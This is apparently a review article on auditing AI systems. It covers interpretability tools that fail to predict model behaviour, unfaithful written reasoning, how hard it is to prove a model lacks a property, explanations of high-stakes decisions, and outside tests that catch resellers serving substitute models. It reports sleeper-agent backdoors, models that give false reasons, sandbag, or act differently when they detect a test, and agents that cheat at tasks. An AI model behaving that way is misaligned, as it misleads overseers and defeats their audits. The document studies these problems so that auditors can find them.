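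A user asked for an explanation of an animation script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a value from 2 to 11. Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers, but with the names `upper` and `lower` it appeared in 57%. Adding a code comment that explained what the two numbers did reduced the error rate only from 87% to 73%. Gemma apparently relied on the names over the arithmetic, even though its answers often worked through each step correctly.

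Each investigation supplied claims for testing the tools, such as "renaming the parameters would change how often this error occurs by at least 30 percentage points". A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and false if it had changed the rate by at most 15. The false claims were plausible because they came from edits that Opus had considered worth trying. A second AI model, the predictor, then estimated the probability that each claim was true, either from the conversation alone or from the conversation and up to five uses of a tool.

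The AUROC scores for 1,294 claims about Gemma were:

| Information given to the predictor | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools didn't help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, either. There was still no gain when Karvonen and colleagues allowed more uses of each tool, restored the claims they had filtered out for quality, or had another model, Claude Fable 5, try to improve the prompts and settings overnight.

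The tools did affect the predictors' verdicts. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus changed its verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to "this edit will make no difference". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the two effects roughly cancelled.

This may be because that tool's descriptions nearly always mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. A language model searched the descriptions for such a statement and found one for three of 479 true claims (0.6%). Searching the descriptions of every word in the conversation, instead of only the words the predictor had selected, raised this to 1.2%. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could already infer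 from the conversation.

Sometimes the autoencoder's descriptions misled the predictor. When a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated function. The descriptions mentioned many famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor classed the default setting as irrelevant. Without the tool, its answer had pointed out that the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt.

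### Secret rules and false reasons

In *Pando* (April 2026), Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues tested whether tools that read a model's internals help most when the model gives false reasons or none. They trained 720 copies of a small model to answer yes or no according to a secret rule. Each question listed ten facts, and the rule used between one and four of them. A model might say yes if oversight was low, logging was off and the risk score was above 70. A third of the models learned to give their true reasons, a third were not trained to give any, and a third learned to cite facts the rule did not use.

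A predictor saw ten questions with the model's answers, worked out a rule and applied it to new questions. This is how often it was right:

| Extra information | Models with true reasons | Models with no reasons | Models with false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Gradient scores (best version) | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
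| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Asking the models worked best when they were truthful, but when they were not, only gradient scores reliably helped, by three to five points. A gradient score estimates how much a slight change to one part of the input would shift the balance between "yes" and "no". Lenders can use related scores to explain single decisions. An AI research agent then spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve on these scores and gained another point or two.

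Zhong and colleagues also examined what each tool measured. For the best gradient method, whether a fact belonged to the secret rule accounted for 56% of the variation in scores. For the sparse autoencoders, it accounted for at most about 2%. Their scores seem to have reflected which facts were in the question rather than which ones the model acted on, much as the descriptions of Gemma named the parts of a behaviour without connecting them.

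### Why the results differ

Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviours are easier to find because they leave anomalies. For example, an investigator looking for a secret word that a model has learned to withhold can search for concepts that are active inside the model but absent from the prompt. The `randomNum` error leaves no such anomaly, because its cause is two ordinary words that anyone can see.

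*Pando* supports this explanation but also refines it. Its rules were planted too, yet the sparse autoencoders still failed. Unlike a secret loyalty, the rules used only facts that were visible in every question. The presence of a foreign concept, rather than planting itself, probably helps an investigator, and planting often introduces such a concept but not always. The uneven results in *AuditBench* show that how the behaviour was introduced also matters. Many hidden flaws in commercial models seem likely to build up gradually over the whole of training. If they do, auditors should expect conditions closer to the harder tests.

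Karvonen and colleagues also barred the predictor from editing the prompt or the activations, because that would have amounted to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. This restriction seriously limits the test, since a real auditor would use a tool's output as a lead and then test it, as the agent did with the model that disliked AI regulation. The success of gradient scores in *Pando* also suggests that the restriction matters, because a gradient approximates the effect of a small intervention. But the leads may not be very useful. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, and gave older models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, the models named the same cause within three guesses at least 60% of the time.

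A third possibility is that prediction is a poor proxy for auditing. Developers don't need a tool to predict the effect of renaming a parameter, because they can easily rename it and see. They use these tools for questions they can't check this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test. Karvonen and colleagues accept this, but argue that a tool's failure on questions with known answers is a reason to doubt it on questions without them. Their argument is persuasive for tools meant to explain behaviour, but it applies less to detectors such as the sleeper-agent probe, which was useful without explaining anything.

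The disagreement with the earlier games is also smaller than "no uplift" suggests. On average across the tools in *AuditBench*, internal access clearly helped with only one of the four groups of models.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many chatbots now write out their reasoning before they answer. People can read this text without special tools, but it can be an unfaithful explanation of the answer. It may include things that are not part of the real reasoning, or omit something that mattered to the answer. Hase and Potts (2026) describe both problems in their instructions to a model in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*.

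Researchers usually test for omissions in a model's reasoning by planting a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B but its reasoning never mentions the professor, the reasoning has left out a cause of the answer. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which a model wrote that it saw no hints in the question and then used one. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison that found reasoning models substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, although it tested only one type of hint on one exam.

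Progress on hint tests may not carry over to ordinary use. Karvonen and colleagues note that Hase and Potts's training method gained 35 percentage points on these tests but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without a hint. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 attempts, and the stated reason was that the show had been a big hit. But the show was also first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 attempts.

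*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors into a model's written reasoning and checks whether the rest of the text follows them, to test whether the reasoning affects the answer. It found that the effect depends on how hard the task is, so an auditor can't assume that a model whose reasoning mattered in one task will be equally transparent in another.

A model's written reasoning is still useful evidence. In Karvonen and colleagues' test, predictions from the conversation alone scored 0.87 when the model had written out its reasoning and 0.81 when it had not, and they think the visible reasoning plausibly helped. An auditor who finds a plan to fake a test result in the reasoning has a good lead and can check whether the model carried it out, but learns much less from finding no such plan.

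Some researchers are trying to check a model's written reasoning against its activations. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, translate the activations behind each word of the reasoning into readable concepts, track these across layers, and train a classifier to recognise the patterns that accompany unfaithful reasoning. They report that the method works across datasets and model designs. Training any such classifier requires examples already known to be faithful or unfaithful, which are easiest to obtain in artificial tests.

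Another approach is to train models to describe themselves better. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and both nearly matched Claude Opus 4.8. To test whether this was self-knowledge, they trained two small models on records of each other's behaviour as well as their own. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other predicted its own. The training seems to have taught them how a particular model tends to behave, which a different model trained on the same records could also learn.

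### Claims that a model lacks a property

A developer may want to claim that its model has no hidden loyalty, or that it does not use an applicant's ethnic origin. Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural tests can show that a capability is present but not that it is absent. Two models can give the same answers to every test question but calculate them differently, so that one fails on the next question. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Standard safety training failed to remove the sleeper agent's backdoor, and more tests with prompts set in 2023 would have found nothing wrong, but a simple probe on the activations detected it. *AuditBench* cites another game in which testers with only black-box access could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming. A formal proof would settle such questions, but no verifier can handle a model of this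 size. On this view, developers can support a claim of absence only by examining the model's internals.

Others argue that the tools are too immature for a court or regulator to rely on. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, point to two peer-reviewed studies that proposed contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right. The networks studied were trained on a well-defined mathematical task, and a chatbot is far harder to interpret. Lin and Liu add that researchers found about a third of a large sparse autoencoder's features missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. Two auditors could therefore examine the same model with different autoencoders and report different features.

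Lin and Liu also reviewed 30 papers in the field and found none with a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims. However, this review used only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section would not appear. Their closer reading of ten papers also found none and is better evidence, although they chose those papers themselves and only one person assessed them.

Barez and colleagues argue for examining a model's internals, but they also warn that doing so can give false reassurance. In their example, a team examines 30% of a model's computation, finds no circuit for deception and concludes that the model is safe, when the circuit could be in the other 70%. In practice, nobody knows how to measure what percentage has been examined. Barez and colleagues recommend that auditors report only what they searched, such as the connections with the top 10% of scores,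 and combine the result with behavioural tests. The 10% cutoff is another chosen parameter. Their survey also lists judging a model's safety from probe results as an inappropriate use of probes.

Both sides can be right, because a method can be necessary in principle and still not work well enough. Evidence from a model's internals is already useful when it reveals a problem. An auditor who finds a hidden behaviour can confirm it by prompting the model until the behaviour appears, just as anyone can check a verifier's counterexample by running the network. When an auditor finds nothing, there is no similar way to confirm the result, so its value depends on how often the method misses problems.

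Auditing games can supply a rough estimate of that. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and uses a method that finds 58% of such behaviours and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the remaining probability is

0.1 × 0.42 / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%

The 58% success rate is the best overall result in *AuditBench*, and it came from a tool that did not use the model's activations. On the models that were hardest to audit, the average success rate was 22%, and finding nothing would only lower the probability of a hidden behaviour from 10% to 8%. These figures also assume that real hidden behaviours are no harder to find than planted ones. Before accepting a claim that a model has no hidden behaviour, a regulator would have to decide what detection rate is high enough and which kinds of planted behaviour the auditor must detect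 at that rate.

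## Experiments on explanations given to people

Judges, loan officers and rejected applicants cannot examine a model's activations, so they need an account they can read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two ways of providing one. A developer can build a model simple enough for people to follow, or keep a complicated model and add an explanation of each output afterwards. In experiments, people who saw such an account often understood the model better or felt more confident, but they seldom made better decisions, and in several experiments they accepted more of the model's mistakes.

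### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin presents a complete model for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested within two years:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
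3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, this list made both kinds of error about as often as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A computer found it in under a minute by looking for the list with the lowest value of

share of past cases misclassified + *λ* × number of rules

The parameter *λ*, which is also chosen, sets how much accuracy to give up for fewer rules. With *λ* = 0.01, an extra rule is worth having only if it corrects at least 1% of the cases. Anyone can see that the first rule applies only to men, and can object to it.

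A scorecard adds up points instead. Rudin reproduces one that predicts arrest within three years of release. It adds one point for two or more prior arrests and another for being aged 18 to 24, and subtracts one for being 40 or over. If no other items apply, a 22-year-old with two prior arrests scores 2, a 73% risk, and a 45-year-old with the same record scores 0, a 27% risk. The Finnish loan score was also a scorecard. An additive model replaces the points with a curve for each factor and adds up the curves' values. For example, risk might fall steeply with age until 30 and then level off.

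### Explanations added afterwards

Many models are too complicated to print out like this. LIME, a method from 2016, explains one output of such a model by fitting a simple formula to the model's behaviour on similar inputs. For a loan application, the software makes many altered copies and runs the model on each. It then looks for the weighted sum that best reproduces the model's scores, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. It might report that each extra 1,000 euros of debt adds two points of risk. This is true only of similar applications, and someone has to choose how similar they must be.

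A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have reversed the decision. In Rudin's example, a rejected applicant would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. Several such changes usually exist, and she points out that the smallest may differ from person to person. One applicant could pay off $1,000 tomorrow, while another would find it easier to work more hours.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a score among the factors behind it. Suppose a lender's model gives points for risk, and a reference customer has 0. Giving that customer the applicant's income raises the score to 10. Giving the customer the applicant's debts instead raises it to 20. Doing both raises it to 50, the applicant's own score. Income and debt together therefore add 20 points more than they do separately, and the method has to share these out. It adds the factors in every possible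 order and averages what each one contributes:

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 10 | 40 |
| Debt first | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

With 20 factors there are more than a million combinations to score, so software usually works from a sample.

The answer depends on the reference customer. Suppose the lender picks one with the same debts as before but the applicant's income. That customer already has 10 points. Switching the income changes nothing, so income gets 0 and debt gets the remaining 40. Neither the model nor the applicant has changed, but the applicant would now hear that income played no part in the refusal. Both calculations are correct, so the reference customer is a chosen parameter too.

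In practice the baseline is often a whole population. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight versions of Shapley values that differ only in how they fill in a missing factor. One uses zeros, another averages, and several draw values from real records. Drawing each value separately can produce impossible people, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history, and the explanation then depends partly on how the model scores them.

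### Tests of faithfulness

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues ran a simple early test of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, which wiped out what it had learned. Some methods still produced nearly the same maps, so those maps could not have been showing what the network had learned. Rudin gives a related example: the map explaining why a picture might show a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map explaining why it might show a transverse flute.

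An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs and be wrong about the reasons for them. Because age and criminal record are correlated with race in the American data, a formula that uses race could predict many of the scores of a model that never uses it. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it inferred from such a formula that COMPAS depended on race. (The gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found does not rest on that formula.)

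Most current tests of whether an explanation is faithful remove information from the input and check the output. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that well-known versions of these tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A sufficiency test keeps only the factors that the explanation names and checks whether the output stays the same. A comprehensiveness test removes those factors and checks whether the output changes. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a missed payment or high debts, an applicant has both, and the explanation names only the missed payment. The lender would still refuse on the missed payment alone, so the explanation passes the sufficiency test. The lender would also refuse without the missed payment, because of the debts, so the explanation fails the comprehensiveness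 test. The explanation is faithful if it claimed that the missed payment was enough for a refusal, but not if it claimed that the refusal depended on the missed payment.

Removing a factor means replacing it with something, so the baseline matters here too. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of explanation methods depends heavily on which baseline is chosen. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) considers a removal test valid only if the model was trained on inputs with similar gaps. Checking that the contributions add up to the score proves very little. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods designed to make the contributions add up pass this check automatically. In the loan example, 50 for income and 0 for debt would also pass.

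Shapley values did poorly in a more direct test on a language model's internal features. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) changed 116 features and compared the effects with those the values implied. The values correlated only weakly with how much each feature mattered (0.26 to 0.28) and had no detectable correlation with the direction of its effect. Companies can also design explanations to mislead, or pick whichever one is hardest to contest.

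Shanklin and colleagues conclude that no test suits every purpose, and that whoever picks one should justify the choice by how people will use the explanation. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, propose grading explanation methods on five levels of evidence. The first level requires an accurate model and an explanation that reflects the model and is relevant to its users. The next three require, in order, review by independent experts, stable results that different readers understand in the same way, and success on dozens of datasets. The highest level requires the method to lead to a new finding that someone confirms in the real world.

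They tried the scheme on four methods. The best one, which looks for interactions between factors such as genes, earned full marks on three levels. In a study of heart disease, laboratory work confirmed four of the five results it had suggested. Yu helped develop all four methods, so someone else should repeat the grading. The examples also come from science and research on language models, and none involved a person contesting a decision.

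### Whether explanations improve decisions

A faithful explanation may still not help the person reading it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. In the first, with 1,250 people, the model used either two or eight factors, and participants either saw its formula or did not. All versions gave the same prices for ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed. People who saw the two-factor formula were best at predicting the model's price. But they followed its advice no more closely than people who used the eight-factor model without seeing its formula, although following it would have made them more accurate.

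The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The effect was small, accounting for about 1% of the variation in participants' corrections, but it appeared again when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 people and lower prices. Information overload seems to have been the cause, because the difference nearly disappeared when participants saw a note that the apartment was unusual.

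Many earlier studies had nevertheless found that explanations improved decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy on their own, the AI with 87%, and people helped by the AI with 75%. When the AI is so much more accurate, anything that makes people defer to it will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand it better.

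They therefore ran a study with 1,626 participants on tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. When judging whether beer reviews were positive, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations also brought no significant gain with book reviews or law school admission questions. When the AI was wrong, explanations made people less accurate on the beer reviews and law questions but more accurate on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes there for themselves.

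*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did not outperform whichever of the two was better alone. A later reanalysis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that the combination tended to beat both when studies gave people explanations and told them whether their answers had been right, but tended to fall short when studies gave explanations without this feedback. These studies differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer, and their participants outperformed both the AI and unaided people, but they did just as well without explanations.

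Language models can write fluent explanations that people generally find convincing. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people judged from a short table of facts whether a student would pass a course or whether a person's income was above a threshold. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied a prediction, either alone or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between these four conditions. Condition accounted for about 1% of the variation in accuracy and about 3% of the variation in how often people followed the AI. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and a good part of the increase was in cases where the AI was wrong.

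The experiment had 80 people in each condition, so it could have missed a small gain in accuracy. Participants got feedback after every decision, which makes it less likely that feedback is enough to make explanations helpful. GPT-4o is now an old model, but Marusich and colleagues compared its explanations with those of newer models and do not expect a very different result.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested explanations on 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, who might make better use of them than people recruited online. The participants completed 3,735 case reviews and saw one of the eight kinds of Shapley explanation or none. No kind made their decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made them more confident in those decisions. Standard measures of faithfulness were also poor predictors of which explanations people found clear. Most of the researchers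 work for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, so they had little to gain from this result.

Explanations do sometimes improve decisions, as they did in a mushroom-picking experiment at a public art festival cited by Marusich and colleagues. They also cite their own earlier work, in which people made better decisions when they saw how uncertain a model was. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) notes that stating uncertainty can reduce people's reliance on language models, whereas explanations can increase it. An accurate statement of uncertainty is probably more useful than an explanation to someone who has to know when to overrule a model.

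### Rudin and London on high-stakes decisions

Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should use readable models in the first place. She disputes the common belief that these are less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions far more. Complicated models also give clerks more chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1% of COMPAS answers, about 73% of the questionnaires will contain at least one error. She suggests banning black boxes from certain decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would only require sellers to report how well readable models do on the same task.

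The philosopher Alex John London argues that in medicine, tested accuracy can matter more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is yet certain why lithium steadies mood. Plausible explanations have also done great harm. Surgeons kept performing radical mastectomies because of a theory about how breast cancer returns, until trials proved the theory false. London calls the preference for a readable system "a lethal prejudice" if that system harms patients by missing more cases of a disease than an opaque one would.

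London and Rudin would interpret differently the well-known case of a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It gave asthma patients a low risk because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the weight given to asthma. London replies that the prediction was right for patients who received the usual care, and that the mistake would be using it to decide who needed that care. He would restrict each system to the exact task it was tested on. That is a good rule, but someone must first notice that a system is being used for a different task, which is easier with a model they can read. Rudin describes a network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which identified the type of equipment rather than anything about the patient. Such a network could score well in testing and then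 become less accurate when a hospital bought new machines.

Others have defended explanations. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, argue that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and that a system doctors ignore will not help their patients. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help doctors justify their decisions and can make doctors and AI more accurate together. The experiments above give little support to the accuracy claim, though most of them tested laypeople.

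Rudin's ban would apply only where a readable model is as accurate as a black box, and London's objection has no force in those cases, so better evidence could settle much of the dispute. Comparisons in which specialists put as much work into the readable model as into its rival, and matched its accuracy, would strengthen Rudin's case. So would experiments in which readers caught faults that testing had missed, though the apartment experiments found the reverse, at least for laypeople. Randomised trials would strengthen London's case if patients did better with a black box than with the best readable model, and continued to do so after the hospital's equipment and patients had changed. The comparison with aspirin is imperfect here because a tablet is the same in every hospital, while a model's accuracy can vary between them.

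In bail and lending, the data come in tables and simple models do about as well as black boxes, so anyone who wants to use a black box should have to show that it performs better. London's case for black boxes is stronger for medical images, where readable models are harder to build. A readable model can still be unfair, as Amsterdam found with its welfare model.

### Grounds for an appeal

These experiments tested people making decisions, not the people affected by them. A loan officer needs to know whether to trust a recommendation, while a rejected applicant needs to know whether the lender had its facts right, whether it was entitled to use them, and what would change the result. An explanation such as "You missed a payment in March" does little to help the officer judge whether the model is reliable, but it can help the applicant, who knows whether it is true.

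American lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values, and Shanklin and colleagues show how this could hide an error. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method credits the first two factors with 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons names the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason on the notice. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

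Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would not always work either. If either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, and the notice would mention neither. The bank's researchers illustrated their method with a very favourable baseline profile, at the 75th percentile on every factor. Shanklin and colleagues take the firmer view that a comparison with applicants who only just qualified would better show where an application fell short.

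Researchers could test whether explanations help people appeal by planting errors in fictitious files, giving participants different kinds of notice, and counting how many find the error and get the decision reversed. None of the individual experiments described above did this.

Counterfactuals can also fail applicants by giving them useful advice but no reason to think the refusal was wrong, as when an applicant hears that $1,000 less debt would have secured the loan. The Finnish applicant's best ground for complaint was itself a counterfactual, that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. A lender that mentioned only changes an applicant could make would not have told him this.

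## Outside tests of AI services in use

Anyone with an account and a list of questions can test a chatbot without asking the company. Testers with only this black-box access have found resellers whose answers do not match those of the model they advertise, and agents that cheat at their tasks. But tests that find no faults are much weaker evidence that a service has none.

### What a clean set of tests rules out

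Suppose a service fails on a share *p* of requests. The chance that *n* independent tests all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1%, 300 tests would all succeed only about 4.9% of the time. A tester who has seen 300 clean answers can therefore reject failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but the true rate could be anything below that. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving gives an upper limit of roughly

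*p* = 3/*n*

The tester needs 30,000 answers without a failure to bring the limit down to one in 10,000. A single failure among 300 tests raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. The tester chooses the confidence level, and at 99% the limit would be 4.6/*n*.

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this calculation in a survey of relays, which are companies that resell access to other companies' models. They asked 19 relays for code and installation instructions, then looked for malicious additions, such as a software package whose name imitates a well-known one. They found none in 1,686 answers, which gives an upper limit of 0.18% on the share of answers with such additions.

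That figure is calculated as if every answer were separate evidence, but the requests were variations on five themes, and most relays answered 50 or 100 of them. If each relay tampers with all of its answers or none of them, the survey amounts to 19 tests, and up to about 15% of relays could be tampering.

The formula also holds only if the tests resemble real use and the system stays the same. Wu and colleagues sent single, harmless requests, and acknowledge that a relay might tamper only in long sessions or when it can access a customer's passwords. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

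### Comparing a service with the advertised model

If a provider offers no cryptographic proof of which model it runs, customers can compare its answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. In 2024 Gao and colleagues did this for commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. For each service, they measured how similar the answers were within each set, the service's and the trusted copy's, and between the two sets. If a service's answers resemble one another more than they resemble the trusted copy's, the service is probably running something different. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) reports that 11 of the 31 services failed the test. A failure doesn't prove fraud, since the provider may have compressed the model or set it up incorrectly.

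Bruckner's own test, from July 2026, needs only one-word answers. He asked 165 models for things like a random number between 1 and 100, in four languages and usually 30 times each. Language models are bad at choosing randomly. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Llama 3.3 favoured 53 and Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. He measured the distance between sets of answers on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The typical distance was 0.14 between two halves of one model's answers, 0.23 between two providers of the same model, and 0.46 between different models.

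In 10 of 34 cases, two providers of the same model were further apart than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner overstates this result by describing these providers as differing more than two distinct models typically do. The typical distance between distinct models is 0.46, well above the 5% threshold. The most extreme pair, two providers of a small Llama model, did exceed that typical distance, at 0.72.

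The whole survey cost under $35, but the method makes too many mistakes to support an accusation by itself. When the threshold is set to make the two error rates equal, the method rejects 7.3% of true claims and accepts 7.3% of false ones. If 50 of 1,000 services were running the wrong model, the test would catch about 46 of them and wrongly flag about 69 of the others.

### Separating rounding from a changed model

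Even a tester who has the model's weights cannot verify a provider's output just by repeating the request, because machines running the same model correctly can round numbers differently. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model received the same input 1,000 times, with deliberate randomness switched off, and produced 80 different outputs. The paper's method removes most of this uncertainty by having the provider and the tester share a random seed, the number that determines a program's "random" choices.

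A language model gives every possible next token a score. In the sampling method that DiFR uses, the software adds noise to each score and picks the highest total:

total = score + *T* × noise

*T* is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. Suppose *T* is 1, the model scores "cat" at 2.0 and "dog" at 1.5, and the seed produces noise of 0.3 for "cat" and 1.0 for "dog". The totals are 2.3 and 2.5, so the model writes "dog". A tester with the same weights and seed will draw the same noise. Rounding might shift a total by 0.01, which is too little to change the word here. If the provider used a compressed model that scored "dog" at 1.1, the total for "dog" would fall to 2.1 and the provider's answer would contain "cat". In the tester's calculation, the total for "cat" is 0.2 below the best total.

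Rounding can change the chosen token only when two totals are nearly tied, so the gaps it leaves are tiny. A different model leaves larger gaps, and the tester averages the gaps over many tokens. In the experiments, more than 98% of an honest provider's tokens matched exactly. The test detected a model compressed to 4-bit numbers almost perfectly within 300 tokens, but it typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect that the provider had stored some intermediate results at 8 bits.

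Karvonen and colleagues say that users must decide which differences count as harmless. For one model, a widely used software package produced gaps about as large as those from the 8-bit storage, even though it was set up correctly. They left the package out of their main definition of honest behaviour. When they accepted several kinds of hardware as honest, the standard version of the test could no longer reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.0 from 1.1 on that model.

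DiFR needs the model's weights, so outsiders can use it only on open models. The provider also has to accept a seed, except at a temperature of zero, where sampling adds no noise. But a dishonest provider could run the right model for zero-temperature requests and a cheaper one for the rest. Companies can also use DiFR to check their own services for bugs. Anthropic once took weeks to notice a bug that made its models put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

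### Testing with text alone

Many providers do not let customers set a seed. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses only the returned text, although the tester still needs a copy of the advertised model. It also considers a subtler kind of cheating, in which the provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model.

The tester uses a copy of the model to score how surprising each answer is. A token adds 0.7 to the score if the copy gives it a probability of one half, and 6.9 if the probability is one in a thousand. The tester then subtracts the score expected for the model's own writing and divides by the usual spread. If the answer scores 58, the expected score is 40 and the spread is 5, the result is (58 − 40)/5 = 3.6.

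Honest providers complicate this because they choose different temperatures, discourage repetition or add their own instructions. These choices tend to shift all the answers together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that stand out. The method therefore finds the temperature at which the scores average zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. With perfectly regular data, fewer than one answer in 200 would do so by chance. To allow for legitimate settings, Mei and colleagues tried 16 to 19 of them and raised an alarm only when more than 5 to 8 answers scored above 3, depending on the model and reply length.

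The researchers tested 26 services that they classed as honest from their documentation and a short check. The test flagged each service in at most 6.9% of simulated audits of 200 requests. The researchers then mixed in answers from other models to imitate a provider that sends 10% of requests to a substitute model. The test detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and reply length. The requests for one audit cost less than 16 cents.

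The test mostly missed the previous release of the same model. When that release ran on its developer's own platform and wrote long answers, the test detected it at most 7% of the time, even when the release supplied a quarter of the replies. This is a serious gap because an old version is a convenient one for a provider to substitute.

The test also flagged a provider that openly added its own instructions, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of those with long ones. *AgentProv* (2026) addresses such false accusations by comparing which software tools a model chooses in set situations, because added instructions affect those choices less than the wording of its answers.

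### Resellers of closed models

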